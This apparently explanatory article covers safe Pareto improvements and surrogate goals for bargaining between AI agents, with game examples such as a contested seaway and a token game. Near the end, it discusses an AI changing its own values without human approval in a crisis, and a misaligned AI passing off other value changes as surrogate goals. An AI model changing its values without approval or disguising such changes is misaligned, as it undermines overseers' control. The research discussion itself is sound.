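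The second condition, *foreknowledge independence*, is that an agent makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its partner wouldn't join. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% whether or not its partner joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the partner wouldn't. This agent meets the first condition but not the second. The same is true of the insistent agents in the table if their principals deployed them because they expected a fallback. Which condition an agent would require of its partner remains an open question.

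Surrogate goals could help with the second condition if an agent adopts them before it decides what to demand. It then cares about losing a harmless clash, which gives it a reason to moderate its demands. An agent that sets its demands first may choose them knowing that it will lose nothing it cares about in a clash.

### Disagreement over the fallback

Choosing a fallback can recreate the original disagreement. In the running game, both players prefer either match to a mismatch, so player 1's agent might propose B as the fallback while player 2's agent proposes S. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*.

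One suggestion is that a player accept whichever safe Pareto improvement (SPI) the others demand, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. This player should still do better than it would in a clash. But if player 2's agent always accepts B as the fallback, player 1's agent gets a payoff of 4 every time by insisting on B. Norm-adaptive agents face the same problem with inflexible partners.

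The 2024 result partly solves the selection problem, because agents that disagree about every better outcome may still both accept (2, 1). They also need a shared rule for choosing among the outcomes they both accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that neither side gains from one rule over another, because each can compensate by changing which outcomes it accepts. That makes the choice of rule a pure coordination problem, which developers could solve with a common technical standard.

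A commenter on the forum version of the 2026 agenda doubts that the fallback is necessary, and expects smart agents with a suitable decision theory to agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni thinks that even advanced AIs might not agree, and sees SPIs as useful because agents can benefit from them without agreeing on how to divide the gains. The fallback would then work like insurance, but it may also lead people to take more risks, as insurance can.

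### Commitments that others can check afterwards

Agents may be unable to verify what their partners want or how their partners would have behaved in other circumstances. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) therefore studies safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) based on promises that outsiders can check by watching the game. Courts could enforce such promises, and a party that broke them could lose its reputation.

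In the main example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part with an announcement or with its navy. Before acting, the countries play a "token game", in which each writes a choice on paper and both reveal their choices at the same time. These choices have no direct effect, but the countries have promised to carry out a particular lottery over real actions for each combination of choices.

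| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs through the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only country 1 sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each original payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2. (The paper lists −5.5 for the last outcome, but this formula gives −4.) This rescaling doesn't change the countries' incentives, so they should make the same choices as before, and neither does worse under any combination of choices. The lotteries can improve on the original payoffs because they include outcomes in which one country takes the whole seaway unopposed. These have a total payoff of 7, compared with 5 when one country takes only the disputed part.

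Unlike surrogate goals, this method doesn't require anyone to change or reveal their goals. But it can't help in the running game. Both matches are already Pareto-optimal, so the token game has to leave their payoffs unchanged. The only rescaling of player 1's payoffs that preserves the 4 and the 2 also preserves the 0, so a mismatch is still worth 0 to them. If the players promised a lottery worth (2, 1) after a mismatch, they would no longer be playing a rescaled version of the same game, because player 1 would lose nothing by insisting on B.

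Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider players that can credibly reveal how they would have played by default. Such players can jointly promise to replace any wasteful outcome with a better one, and this would work in the running game. However, an agent would need to prove what it would have done, and the evidence for that may be missing.

### Keeping the option open

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) without special encouragement, but that people or earlier AIs could accidentally remove the option. For example, two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either learns what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two clash, but the other might then exploit that promise by demanding more.

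Safety rules could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Developers might forbid it to change its values without human approval, and in a crisis it might be unable to reach anyone to ask. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for this case and expects it to add little risk of misalignment. Developers would need to word the exception carefully, since a misaligned AI could present some other change to its values as a surrogate goal.

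The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, fail to suggest an SPI when one would clearly help, or misunderstand what an SPI is. It plans to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between language-model agents that delegate to other agents. It will also check whether giving models reading material about SPIs improves their behaviour.

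DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even with substantial background material. He also warns that clear failures may be rare in the planned tests and that the results may not carry over to future systems. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) address the related practical problem of how to give surrogate goals to agents built on language models.
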